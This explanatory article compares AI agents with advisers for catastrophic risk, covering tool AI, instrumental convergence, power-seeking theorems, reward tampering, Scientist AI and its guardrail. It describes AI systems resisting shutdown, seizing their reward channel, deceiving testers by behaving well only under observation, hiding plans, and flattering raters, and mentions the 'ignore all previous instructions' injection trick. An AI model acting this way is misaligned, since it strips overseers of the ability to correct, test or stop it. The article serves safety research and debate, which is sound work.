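# Are superintelligent AI agents more dangerous than AI systems that only advise?

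## What is the difference between an AI agent and an AI adviser?

An AI agent observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal, with little human direction between steps. For example, a coding assistant that edits files, runs the tests and fixes its own errors is an agent. An AI adviser gives answers, forecasts or plans and leaves every action to people, as when a chatbot explains a contract to a lawyer. Older texts call such a system "tool AI" or an "oracle". Since at least 2012, researchers have argued over how much this difference matters for the safety of superintelligent systems, which would be far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks.

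The dispute is about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control, up to extinction. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) link the most severe dangers to autonomous agents and propose Scientist AI, a capable system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. They acknowledge that opinions vary on how likely disaster is, but argue for caution because it would be so severe.

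The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The usual explanation for how this might happen is misalignment, which is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to help cause harm. An adviser can clearly be misused, but it is much harder to determine whether one could also cause a loss of control.

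Companies and researchers use the word "agent" for very different things, which makes the dispute harder to follow. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces its use in computing to a 1973 paper and quotes a 1995 warning by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings that it might become a "noise term". The AI company Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, applies it wherever a language model decides the control flow of an application. By that definition, a help-desk program that uses a model to pick between two canned replies would qualify. Bent proposes a stricter definition, which a basic chatbot does not meet. An agent must measurably change its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and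 keep a record of the state of things from one interaction to the next. Systems that meet these requirements still differ a great deal, and Bent grades them on five scales, including autonomy and the complexity of their goals.

### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

Bent's criteria are meant to make research comparable, whereas Bengio and colleagues are concerned with danger. They start from decision theory, where a rational agent acts as though it has beliefs and preferences and picks the action with the best expected result. That is, it chooses the action a that maximises the sum of P(s | a) × U(s) over all outcomes s, where P(s | a) is the probability it gives to outcome s if it does a, and U(s) is the value it puts on s. No real system computes this sum exactly, so they ask to what degree a system has each of three properties. Roughly, affordances determine which actions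 a are available, goal-directedness supplies a U that favours some outcomes over others, and intelligence determines how good the estimates of P are and how well the system searches for the best action.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples in increasing order: a weighing scale can only display a number, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Bengio and colleagues place a person with locked-in syndrome at the bottom of the range, since such a person may be brilliant but cannot act on the world. An AI system on a sealed computer ranks a little higher, because it exchanges messages with its operators and can affect the world through them. Every adviser also ranks above the bottom, because giving an answer is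 itself a small affordance.

Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to favour some outcomes over others, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it favours winning over losing, but an image classifier trained only to match its observations does not. The property is a matter of degree, since counting errors on one category double would give the classifier a slight preference. A language model that only reproduces the statistics of human text has no goal of its own in this sense, but it can acquire one through further training or through an instruction to write what a person with a certain aim would write.

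Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. It also comes in degrees, and it can be narrow. A self-driving car, for example, pursues a goal and acts on the road, but its knowledge hardly extends beyond driving. Bengio and colleagues think people might be able to operate such narrow agents safely if their limited capabilities keep the risk of losing control small enough.

Bengio and colleagues' central claim is that a system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe, so eliminating any one would deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. A year later Fornasiere and colleagues, an overlapping group, wrote more cautiously that removing one property "substantially reduces" the risk. The cautious version fits the premise better, because if each property is a matter of degree, a designer will usually lower it rather than remove it, and then has to know how low is low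 enough. The claim also applies only to the machine by itself. Someone who asks an adviser for a weapon design supplies the goal and the ability to act, so the person and the adviser together have all three properties. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and look to technical guardrails, security and law to deal with it.

### One task, done two ways

On the evening of a heat wave, demand on a regional power grid is climbing and one transmission line is overheating. If that line trips, its load will shift to the neighbouring lines and may trip them too.

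Control-room staff give an adviser the demand forecast, the state of each line and a list of available generators, and ask how to avoid a blackout. The adviser returns a plan: start two gas turbines, raise output at a plant on the far side of the overheating line, and cut power to one industrial estate if the frequency drops below a stated value. An engineer reads the plan, asks why the estate should lose power before the suburb next to it, strikes out one step and enters the rest. The engineer can stop before asking, after reading the plan, or between any two commands. If the adviser crashes, the grid equipment keeps its current settings.

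The staff give an agent a goal (keep the power on and the lines within their limits) and access to the meters, turbines and breakers. Every few seconds the agent reads the meters, then chooses and sends commands. People can still intervene, but at different points than with an adviser. Beforehand, they can block its access to certain breakers or have the control software hold large cuts until an engineer approves. While it runs, they can watch the log and revoke its access. Revoking access helps only if someone notices the trouble in time, the agent can't control the switch used to cut it off, and someone can take over the grid in the middle of a manoeuvre. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says agents are a concern because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does damage.

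The engineer's veto protects the grid only to the extent that the engineer understands the plan. If the plan has two hundred switching operations and the staff have ninety seconds to review it, whoever approves it has checked almost nothing, and the adviser effectively controls the grid. An agent that must wait for permission at every breaker, on the other hand, works much like an adviser. Much of the safety in this example comes from the time and understanding people have before a command takes effect, and both can vary between control rooms that use the same type of system.

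### How developers turn a chat model into an agent

Developers train today's models in two main stages. In pre-training, they feed billions or trillions of examples to a neural network, a program built from layers of simple units with adjustable connections. An algorithm adjusts the connections each time the network makes a wrong prediction, which for a language model means wrongly guessing how a text continues. The trained model imitates human writing and can also reproduce the purposes people have when they write. Bengio and colleagues point out that a prompt may call up a persona with goals that nobody stated. The second stage is post-training, much of which uses reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rewards some and penalises others, and the connections are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may reflect the preferences of human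 raters or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works.

The result is still a program that takes in text and returns text. A scaffold, which is ordinary code around the model, turns it into an agent. The scaffold puts a goal and a list of available commands into the model's input, and the model returns text that names a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result (a web page, an error message, a meter reading) to the input, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model reports that the task is complete or the scaffold reaches a step limit. A file can serve as memory between calls. None of this requires changing the model. In the grid example, a few lines of code would enter the commands as the engineer did, but without reading them.

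So no one can tell an adviser from an agent by looking at the model alone. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn their own design into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out each answer and feeding back what happened. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that its guarantees about the model do not rule out the model's use inside an agentic system. Training largely determines whether a model has goals of its own, but the scaffold determines what the model can do and can also give it a goal.

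### Where the question came from

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posed the question in roughly its present form in a May 2012 post called *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. The institute hoped to make future AI safe by giving it a "Friendly" utility function, a formal statement of what to maximise that agrees with what humans want. Karnofsky thought that even if a team had checked such a function very carefully, switching the system on would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster. He proposed building tools instead, modelled on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can take that route, change the settings or ignore it.

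Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A. A tool summarises the calculation for the user, including A's likely effects and the other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate calculating from executing, they can always have the system summarise the calculation instead of acting on it. Karnofsky held that an advanced AI in tool mode would be extraordinarily useful and "far more safe".

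Karnofsky also distinguished his tool from an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) had examined an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. Karnofsky objected that discussions of oracles assumed a boxed agent whose drives its keepers must contain, whereas a tool would have no drives. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the institute answered him in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012).

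Karnofsky's tool combines two features that can occur separately: its output goes to a person, and no part of it is trying to maximise anything. Google Maps has both because programmers wrote both steps. A chatbot trained with reinforcement learning has the first feature, since its answers only appear on a screen. But it may lack the second. If raters' approval supplied the reward, training has shaped the answers to win approval, and nobody wrote the "summarise" step by hand. Karnofsky also expected advanced AI to normally take the form of tools, since nearly all software of his day worked that way, but the leading companies have since turned to building agents.

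More of the debate's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 15*, Grace's (2014) summary of the relevant chapter, explains that an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out one high-level command and waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A tool is a system that its designers did not intend to seek goals. Staff running the grid would ask an oracle how to get through the evening, order a genie to get them through it, and leave a sovereign to run the network for years. Bostrom thought that each type could more or less emulate the others, and that it was less obvious than it looks which types are safer. For instance, a genie or a sovereign might describe what it was about to do and wait before doing it. Grace doubted how far such previews would help. If a plan has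 a subtle flaw, the description has to highlight the exact detail people would object to, and a system that has misunderstood their values may fail to identify it.

Grace also suggested sorting the types by how goal-directed a system is and how much ongoing influence people have over what it does. The term "adviser" only partly determines where a system falls. It covers both Karnofsky's tool, which has no goals, and an oracle that pursues goals but can act only by giving answers. An argument that one of these is safe may not apply to the other.

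### Three meanings of "distinctive risk"

Those who say that agents carry a distinctive risk may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be worthless for another.

They may mean a difference in kind, where an agent can cause some catastrophe that an adviser cannot. The most obvious example is a system that copies itself to other machines to avoid shutdown, since an adviser has no means of copying anything. Bengio and colleagues come closest to this meaning when they claim that danger requires all three properties. This is a strong claim, because a single credible way for advice to lead to the same catastrophe would disprove it.

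People who call agents more dangerous may also mean that an agent is more likely to cause a disaster, even though an adviser could lead to the same one. Karnofsky, for example, calls the tool "far more safe" but doesn't call it harmless. A story in which advice ends in mass death doesn't refute this claim. Testing it would require estimates of how often each system goes wrong at equal capability and on the same work, and these are hard to get for catastrophes that have never happened.

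The remaining meaning is a residual difference, the extra risk from an agent once both systems have the best realistic safeguards. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues use "residual harm" in a related way, for the harm still expected from a system behind a guardrail, a check that blocks an answer or action when its estimated harm passes a set threshold. A grid company choosing between two products would care most about this residual difference, which need not match the others. An agent with locked breakers and an independent cut-off might be no riskier than a hurried engineer with an adviser, even if the same agent would be far riskier without those limits. The difference could also grow if a capable agent learned to get around safeguards that work well on a system that only answers questions.

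## Why might a goal-seeking system be dangerous in a way an adviser is not?

The usual case for a distinctive risk from agents assumes neither malice nor consciousness in the machine. It has four premises:

1. Training gives a system goals that nobody specified exactly.
2. For most goals, it helps to survive, to hold resources and to be free of interference.
3. A capable enough system that can act in the world can obtain these things.
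4. People may not notice what is happening, or may not manage to stop it, in time.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance.

Premise 1 is false of Karnofsky's goal-free tool, so survival would serve no purpose for it. For an oracle with goals, premise 3 is weaker but still applies, because its answers can influence people. With either kind of adviser, a person can read the answer before anything happens, which makes premise 4 less likely to hold.

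### Goals that nobody chose

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, even when the score fails to capture what the developers wanted. This failure is called goal misspecification. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes a case in which researchers rewarded a simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

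Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correctly specified. Bengio and colleagues describe a video-game agent whose trainers rewarded it only for collecting a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. Collecting the coin and reaching the end had earned much the same rewards in training, so the rewards did little to favour one goal over the other.

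Words like "goal" and "seek" are shorthand here. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio compares them to saying that a plant seeks sunlight. After training, the system behaves as if rewards were still coming, which is enough to make its behaviour predictable. Bengio adds that some goals are vague from the start. For example, a chat model rewarded for raters' approval can gain it by flattering or deceiving them.

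Writing a better score is hard because a complete specification would have to list every unacceptable behaviour, and there are too many. Bengio and colleagues compare the task to drafting laws without loopholes, because a company's lawyers can understand exactly what a tax law is for and still find a legal way around it.

Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the argument, accepts that goals will often come out somewhat wrong. But he points out that an AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, and no one would need to fear it. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about people losing control, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that loss. Thorstad finds no example of misgeneralisation close to this, and notes that many of the known cases involve very simple systems. He also told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI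 model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This test shows a difference from the tomato agent, which had no concept of what the watering was for. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do after long training on results, when no one is asking it about ethics. Thorstad's point about degree is harder to answer, because the tomato and coin cases show that goals can come out wrong, but not how wrong the goals of a much more capable system would be.

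### Why survival helps with almost any goal

Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper, *The basic AI drives*, that very different AI systems would develop some of the same drives. In Bostrom's 2012 version, now the standard one, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, which are goals that help achieve something else. Reaching these goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. The usual examples are staying in operation, gaining resources and control, and self-improvement.

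The agent running the power grid in the earlier example has the goal of keeping the lights on. Nobody told it to protect itself, but it can't balance the load while it is off. If it ranks plans only by how long the lights stay on, and no other system would do the job as well, it will rank plans in which the staff switch it off below plans in which they don't. An adviser in the same control room would have this reason to avoid being switched off only if its training had somehow given it the same goal.

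Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of Bostrom's thesis often conflate: that power is useful for most goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. The first doesn't establish the other two. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A machine with comparable scruples wouldn't disempower anyone. Much of the danger therefore depends on whether training reliably produces scruples that hold when an agent could gain a great deal of power.

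### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. To illustrate their result, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to a single end state S, or stay on and choose among three end states, A, B and C. It remains permanently in whichever state it enters. The reward for each of the four states is drawn at random, independently and from the same continuous range, so ties don't occur. If the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, its best policy is to head for the state with the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best one time in four and staying on is best the other three.

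If an agent that stays on can reach n end states, the fraction becomes n/(n + 1), which is 99.9% for a thousand end states. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where an early death leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open.

The result doesn't depend on random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 10, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. S gets the largest reward in 6 of these, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for two separate sets of long-run outcomes, where the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller. For any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

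They also define the power of a state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. V* is the total reward that the best policy would collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Power in this sense is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state that offers a choice between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3.

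These proofs rest on strong assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, its policy is exactly optimal, and shutdown is permanent. "Most" means most arrangements of rewards, all weighted equally, although developers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

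Later work relaxed the requirement that agents be optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to any decision-making that depends on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the prediction to trained systems, but only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". That is a serious restriction, because trained systems can end up pursuing something other than what their trainers rewarded, as the coin-game agent did.

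Thorstad uses the same kind of counting to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose shutdown leads to a "Dreamland" of many harmless states in which the system counts sheep, instead of to one blank state. If the agent can settle in ten such states, against three for staying on, random rewards favour shutdown ten times in thirteen. Either this trick works and the danger is easy to fix, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, and counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. Thorstad also observes that most rearrangements of his own values would have him robbing old ladies instead of helping them across the street. This doesn't make him likely to rob anyone, because his upbringing didn't select his values at random.

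The objection shows that the theorem can't be treated as a forecast of what trained models will do, but the theorem still gives a reason not to assume that an agent will accept shutdown by default. Developers have to give the agent goals that favour accepting it, and premise 1 concerns whether they can. The theorem gives no particular reason to expect resistance from a pure predictor, trained only by scoring its answers against a fixed record, because no reward depends on whether the predictor stays on.

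### Agents that take control of their own reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) examines an agent that has to work out its goal from the rewards it receives. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the idea with an imaginary magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The box gives the developers a perfect measure of what they value, which no real developer has. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

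After a while, two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number the camera sees. To find out which, the agent can put a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward matches the paper, so the agent drops the first explanation. From then on, the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees and making sure nobody interferes.

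An agent rewarded for seeing a 1 could hold up a sheet with a 1 on it, but that wouldn't be enough, because someone might take the sheet away. The agent will choose actions that raise its chance of permanent maximum reward, even if only from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter write in The Decoder that more energy can always reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans". People would compete with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth and would lose.

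The argument depends on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, including where its rewards come from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation its developers had in mind.
4. It can test the explanations cheaply.
5. It is possible for an agent to gain enough power to secure its reward.
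6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in direct competition.

Each of these can fail. Cohen thinks the third fails for a chess program, since "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth simulating a chess game. He has also designed an agent that breaks the second. The 2022 paper discusses several possible ways out, and two of them would bring a system closer to an adviser. The system could imitate people, or it could be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for the very near future. In the interview, Cohen agrees that ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns to give the right label or the next word, could count as an extremely myopic form of reinforcement learning. A system trained only in this way has no long-term reward to protect.

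Critics dispute whether trained agents aim at reward. They say that rewards adjust the network during training, but the finished agent may be able to identify where its rewards came from and still pursue a different goal. Cohen responds in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, the agent has to work out what produces reward in each new game and then pursue it. It would then try the same approach elsewhere, because it worked in the games.

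Cohen's example shows that such an agent needs an accurate idea of what earns reward, but not that it would seize the camera. An agent with the goal "do what counts as success in this game" would have earned the same rewards in training. As in the coin problem, nobody can tell in advance which goal the agent would learn. If it learned some other long-range goal, the 2022 argument would no longer apply, but premises 1 and 2 still would. In the same essay, Cohen puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more, based on estimates he describes as optimistically biased. The figure combines his own guesses about laws, governments and each assumption, so it mainly shows how seriously he takes the argument.

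### More capability, and tests that may not help

If the four premises are right, risk should grow with capability. Premise 3 is false for weak agents but becomes true at some point as agents improve. Cohen doesn't expect AI with only human-level ability to be an existential danger, except by helping to build something stronger. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an agent determined to preserve itself might keep to a mutually beneficial deal with people while it was too weak to win a conflict. They compare it to a bear cub that does tricks for fish until it grows up and realises it can take the fish. On this view, years of good behaviour from weaker agents are little evidence of how stronger ones will behave.

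Bengio and colleagues also appeal to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose developers want A, which is hard to define, and train a system on B, a practical substitute. At first, improving B also improves A. Past some point, A gets worse while B keeps rising. A more capable system pushes B further, so the same small difference between A and B does more damage.

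But greater capability should also narrow the gap. Thorstad argues that systems trained on a wide range of situations misgeneralise less, much as people do, and that any current language model can explain why collecting keys is pointless in a game about opening chests. This is plausible for everyday mistakes, but the benefit depends on the system using its better understanding to do what people meant, and Goodhart's law is a problem when the system doesn't do that.

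Developers would normally settle such doubts by testing. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in the journal *Science*, argue that this won't work for the systems that matter most. They extend the incentive to deceive people and escape their control to "long-term planning agents" in general, and think tests of sufficiently capable ones are unlikely to reveal it. (For this reason they would forbid developers to build them.)

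Suppose engineers give the grid agent a chance to disable its off-switch in a simulated control room. If the agent can't tell the simulation from the real thing, leaving the switch alone is good evidence that it is safe. If it can tell, the engineers learn nothing when it passes, because even a dangerous agent would leave the switch alone to avoid being caught and then retrained or replaced. They could make the test so realistic that no agent could recognize it as a test, but with a very capable agent, that might require a real opportunity to escape. Tests can also mislead when the agent isn't deceiving anyone. The coin-game agent would have passed every test in which the coin lay at the end of the level.

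A problem with arguing that an agent might behave well only during tests is that believers in the danger can then dismiss any reassuring result. The argument is most convincing for agents that can recognise a test and have some reason to behave differently in one. For weaker agents, passing is still some evidence of safety. An adviser has the advantage that testers can examine exactly what it will do in use, which is give answers. But an adviser with hidden goals could also give better answers when it recognised a test, so this advantage is much greater if training has left it without such goals.

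### Skill at long tasks and "wanting"

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of the institute Karnofsky criticised), believes that a system good at long, difficult tasks will almost inevitably "want" things in a behavioural sense, meaning that it keeps steering towards the same result despite obstacles. A chess program "wants" checkmate in this sense because it reaches checkmate against many different defences. Real-world projects constantly run into surprises, and a system that was diverted by each one would never finish.

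Soares adds that these wants may not match what the system was trained for. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people invented birth control. He therefore fears that developers will build a system that can overcome many kinds of obstacles but pursues a slightly wrong goal, and that it will treat people who try to switch it off as another obstacle.

Soares describes his first claim as almost tautological, and says he offers even less argument for the second. The first is convincing if it means only that finishing a long task takes persistence. It doesn't follow that the persistence extends beyond the task. The chess program never stops trying to win, but it doesn't pursue anything after the game. An agent might likewise overcome every technical fault in a year-long project and still stop when its operator told it to, if training had made stopping on request part of its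 goal. Soares would answer that no one yet knows how to give a system the right goals.

His claim is also a problem for advisers. If writing an excellent ten-year plan takes the same skill as carrying one out, a highly capable adviser may want things too, and premise 1 would apply to it. But an adviser that writes a plan and never sees the results doesn't have to keep adjusting to surprises, because the people who carry out the plan do that.

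### Would a general intelligence question a ruinous command?

In the *Noema* essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) reject the idea of an all-powerful machine that ruins the world by following an instruction literally, because they think the idea contradicts itself. A chess engine can follow instructions literally because its goal is fixed and every position it meets is a legal one. A system with general competence has to cope with situations its builders never foresaw. People do this partly by stepping back and asking whether a plan still makes sense, and Archer and Suhendra regard that ability as part of pursuing a goal in the real world. They conclude that a truly general intelligence would question a ruinous command.

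The standard reply is that an AI can understand the purpose of a command without caring about it. Bengio and colleagues write that an AI pursuing a harmful subgoal may not realise that it is acting against people's wishes, or may "simply not care", because the harmful path still earns the most expected reward. The tax lawyers mentioned earlier understand the law, and a fraudster often understands exactly what the victim wants and uses that understanding to commit the fraud. A superintelligent agent might see at once that its operators would hate its plan, and hide it for that reason.

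Archer and Suhendra could answer that real reflection covers goals as well as the means to them, so a general intelligence would ask whether its goal was worth having. Perhaps it would, but it would have to judge the goal by some standard, and their argument doesn't guarantee that the standard would be human welfare. Even people who reflect carefully on their lives reach very different conclusions about what matters.

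Archer and Suhendra don't think today's language models have this ability. They call the models "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their context has begun and can't recognise when it has become absurd. They conclude that recent incidents of apparent rebellion show the limits of AI's generality. Yet premise 3 doesn't require general intelligence in their sense. A system could be superhuman at breaking into computers and still be unable to step back from an absurd plan. An agent like this would carry the plan out, whereas an adviser would only write it down, giving a person the chance to notice that it was absurd.

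## Can a highly capable system be trained only to answer?

Today's chat models could pick up hidden goals at both stages of their training, first by imitating people and then by learning to please raters. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the research organisation LawZero to develop a system that avoids both problems. LawZero's design, Scientist AI, has a central component that learns only to estimate what is true.

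In 2026 Bengio and colleagues described this component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and gets back 0.05. Ordinary language models also calculate probabilities, but for the next word of a text. A model trained on thousands of horoscopes can predict the text of a new one very well, but its predictions don't show whether horoscopes come true.

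### Sorting facts from claims

The first step is to turn raw text into statements that are either true or false, and to label each as a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven result. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" can be true. When the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the dataset records only that the society made this claim in 2025. The Predictor should give the claim itself a tiny probability, because it conflicts with nearly everything else in the data.

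The sorting should remove the reason to imitate. A language model trained on a blackmailer's letters learns to write such letters, whereas the Predictor learns that certain people write them in certain circumstances. LawZero also expects the sorting to weaken a trick used against chatbots, in which a user's message or a web page includes a command to ignore all previous instructions. The Predictor would treat the command as a fact about what somebody wrote.

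However, Bengio and colleagues have so far specified only requirements for the sorting step, not an algorithm that meets them. Some statements are hard to sort. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, but researchers infer this from many studies rather than measuring it directly. Under the rule above, a textbook that asserts it is therefore only a source making a claim. A temperature reading in a journal article is both a measurement and something an author reports.

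Sorting most of the world's text into claims and observations would take a machine. If that machine were a language model, its blind spots would affect what the Predictor treats as fact. Bengio and colleagues expect errors to be rare and would limit the damage by treating a record as a claim unless it is clearly an observation. This would make the Predictor less likely to accept a falsehood as fact, but would leave it almost no direct observations to learn from in history, politics or business.

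### From records to probabilities

Developers would train the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with initial beliefs, called the prior, and updating them on all the data. The prior gives more weight to simpler accounts of how the world works. For a statement y in a context x, the target is P(y | x, D), where D is the dataset.

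Suppose the reasoner starts with a 20% probability that a new drug works, and the manufacturer then announces that it does. If manufacturers announce this for 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't, the probability rises only to about 27%. A trial result that occurs with 90% of working drugs and 10% of useless ones would then raise it to about 77%. A thousand websites copying the announcement would hardly change the probability, although they could strongly affect a model that learns to continue text.

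No computer could calculate the posterior exactly for every statement, so a neural network approximates it. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the model, and never on the effects those answers would have, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

When a question is too hard to answer in one step, a second trained component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements relevant to it. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over several sets of statements. For the drug, the Explainer might generate "the trial was randomised" and "the manufacturer chose which results to publish". For a mathematical conjecture, it might generate the steps of a proof. People can read these statements to see what an answer is based on.

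The Explainer is also used during training, when it has to include "this claim is true" among the possible explanations for each claim a source makes. The Predictor therefore has to estimate whether claims are true even in fields where the data contain few direct observations.

But "this claim is true" might come to mean something else inside the network, such as "educated people would agree with this". Bengio and colleagues argue that truth is the simpler explanation of the data. One fact about a chemical compound can account for laboratory readings, articles in several languages and a failed product, while an account based only on what people say needs a separate explanation for each. They treat this as an assumption to be tested, for instance by checking whether the Predictor's answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. The argument is convincing for chemistry but weaker where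 most people share the same mistake and few measurements contradict it, because common opinion then explains the records about as well as truth does.

The Explainer also might not reveal everything the network had learned. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved it, because a network could hold beliefs that it can't express in words.

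### Training that ignores consequences

Outcome-based training rewards a system for the results its outputs bring about. Scientist AI instead requires consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a system's outputs on the world never influence how developers adjust it. They fix the dataset in advance, and each adjustment depends only on how far the Predictor's answers are from the posterior. The same rule applies when they choose between saved versions of the network, so they can't keep a version because its users were happiest, or even because its forecasts turned out best after release. They can add later events to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

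The Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. The claim "Wheat prices will rise if this forecast appears in the newspapers" is either true or false, so training can score the Predictor's answer about it like any other, without rewarding the Predictor for making prices rise.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the formal definition with a counter that moves one step left or right. In a simplified version, if the Predictor gives a probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the real probability. Any forecast in that range is accurate, so requiring accuracy alone wouldn't stop the Predictor from steering the counter to position +5. To do this, it would have to favour steps to the right everywhere below +5, including at −3 and +3.

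But left and right are interchangeable in this example, so a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat them as mirror images. If it favours right at −3, it must favour left at +3 by the same amount, so it can't steer the counter to +5 from both sides. It could still steer the counter to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require only the training process to be symmetric, since a half-trained network will make lopsided errors, and they accept that outsiders would find it hard to verify this symmetry from a system's behaviour.

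Ordinary pre-training nearly meets the requirement, because it scores a model against a fixed body of text. Its weakness is that the model learns to imitate that text, which the sorting step addresses. The ban on consequences mainly rules out the reinforcement learning that comes after pre-training. A company might find the ban hard to keep over several generations of a product. If it drops a version that customers dislike and builds on one they like, it has selected a Predictor for its effects on people, even if the training code never refers to those effects.

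### The guardrail and the toxin recipe

A Predictor with no stake in the outcome would estimate a poisoner's chance of success just as it would a doctor's. LawZero says the Predictor could predict whether an action would violate a moral principle but wouldn't care about the principle. The design therefore places a guardrail between the Predictor and the user.

In LawZero's example, a user enters the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the recipe works. Before releasing this figure, the scaffold checks the probability of an outcome that the designers have marked as harmful, both if the system answers and if it stays silent. Answering has a 30% chance of causing harm, which is far too high, so the user receives a symbol meaning "no prediction" instead of the 55% figure.

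The guardrail's rule, in simplified form, is to withhold an answer when

logit(chance of harm if the system answers) − logit(chance of harm if it stays silent) ≥ α

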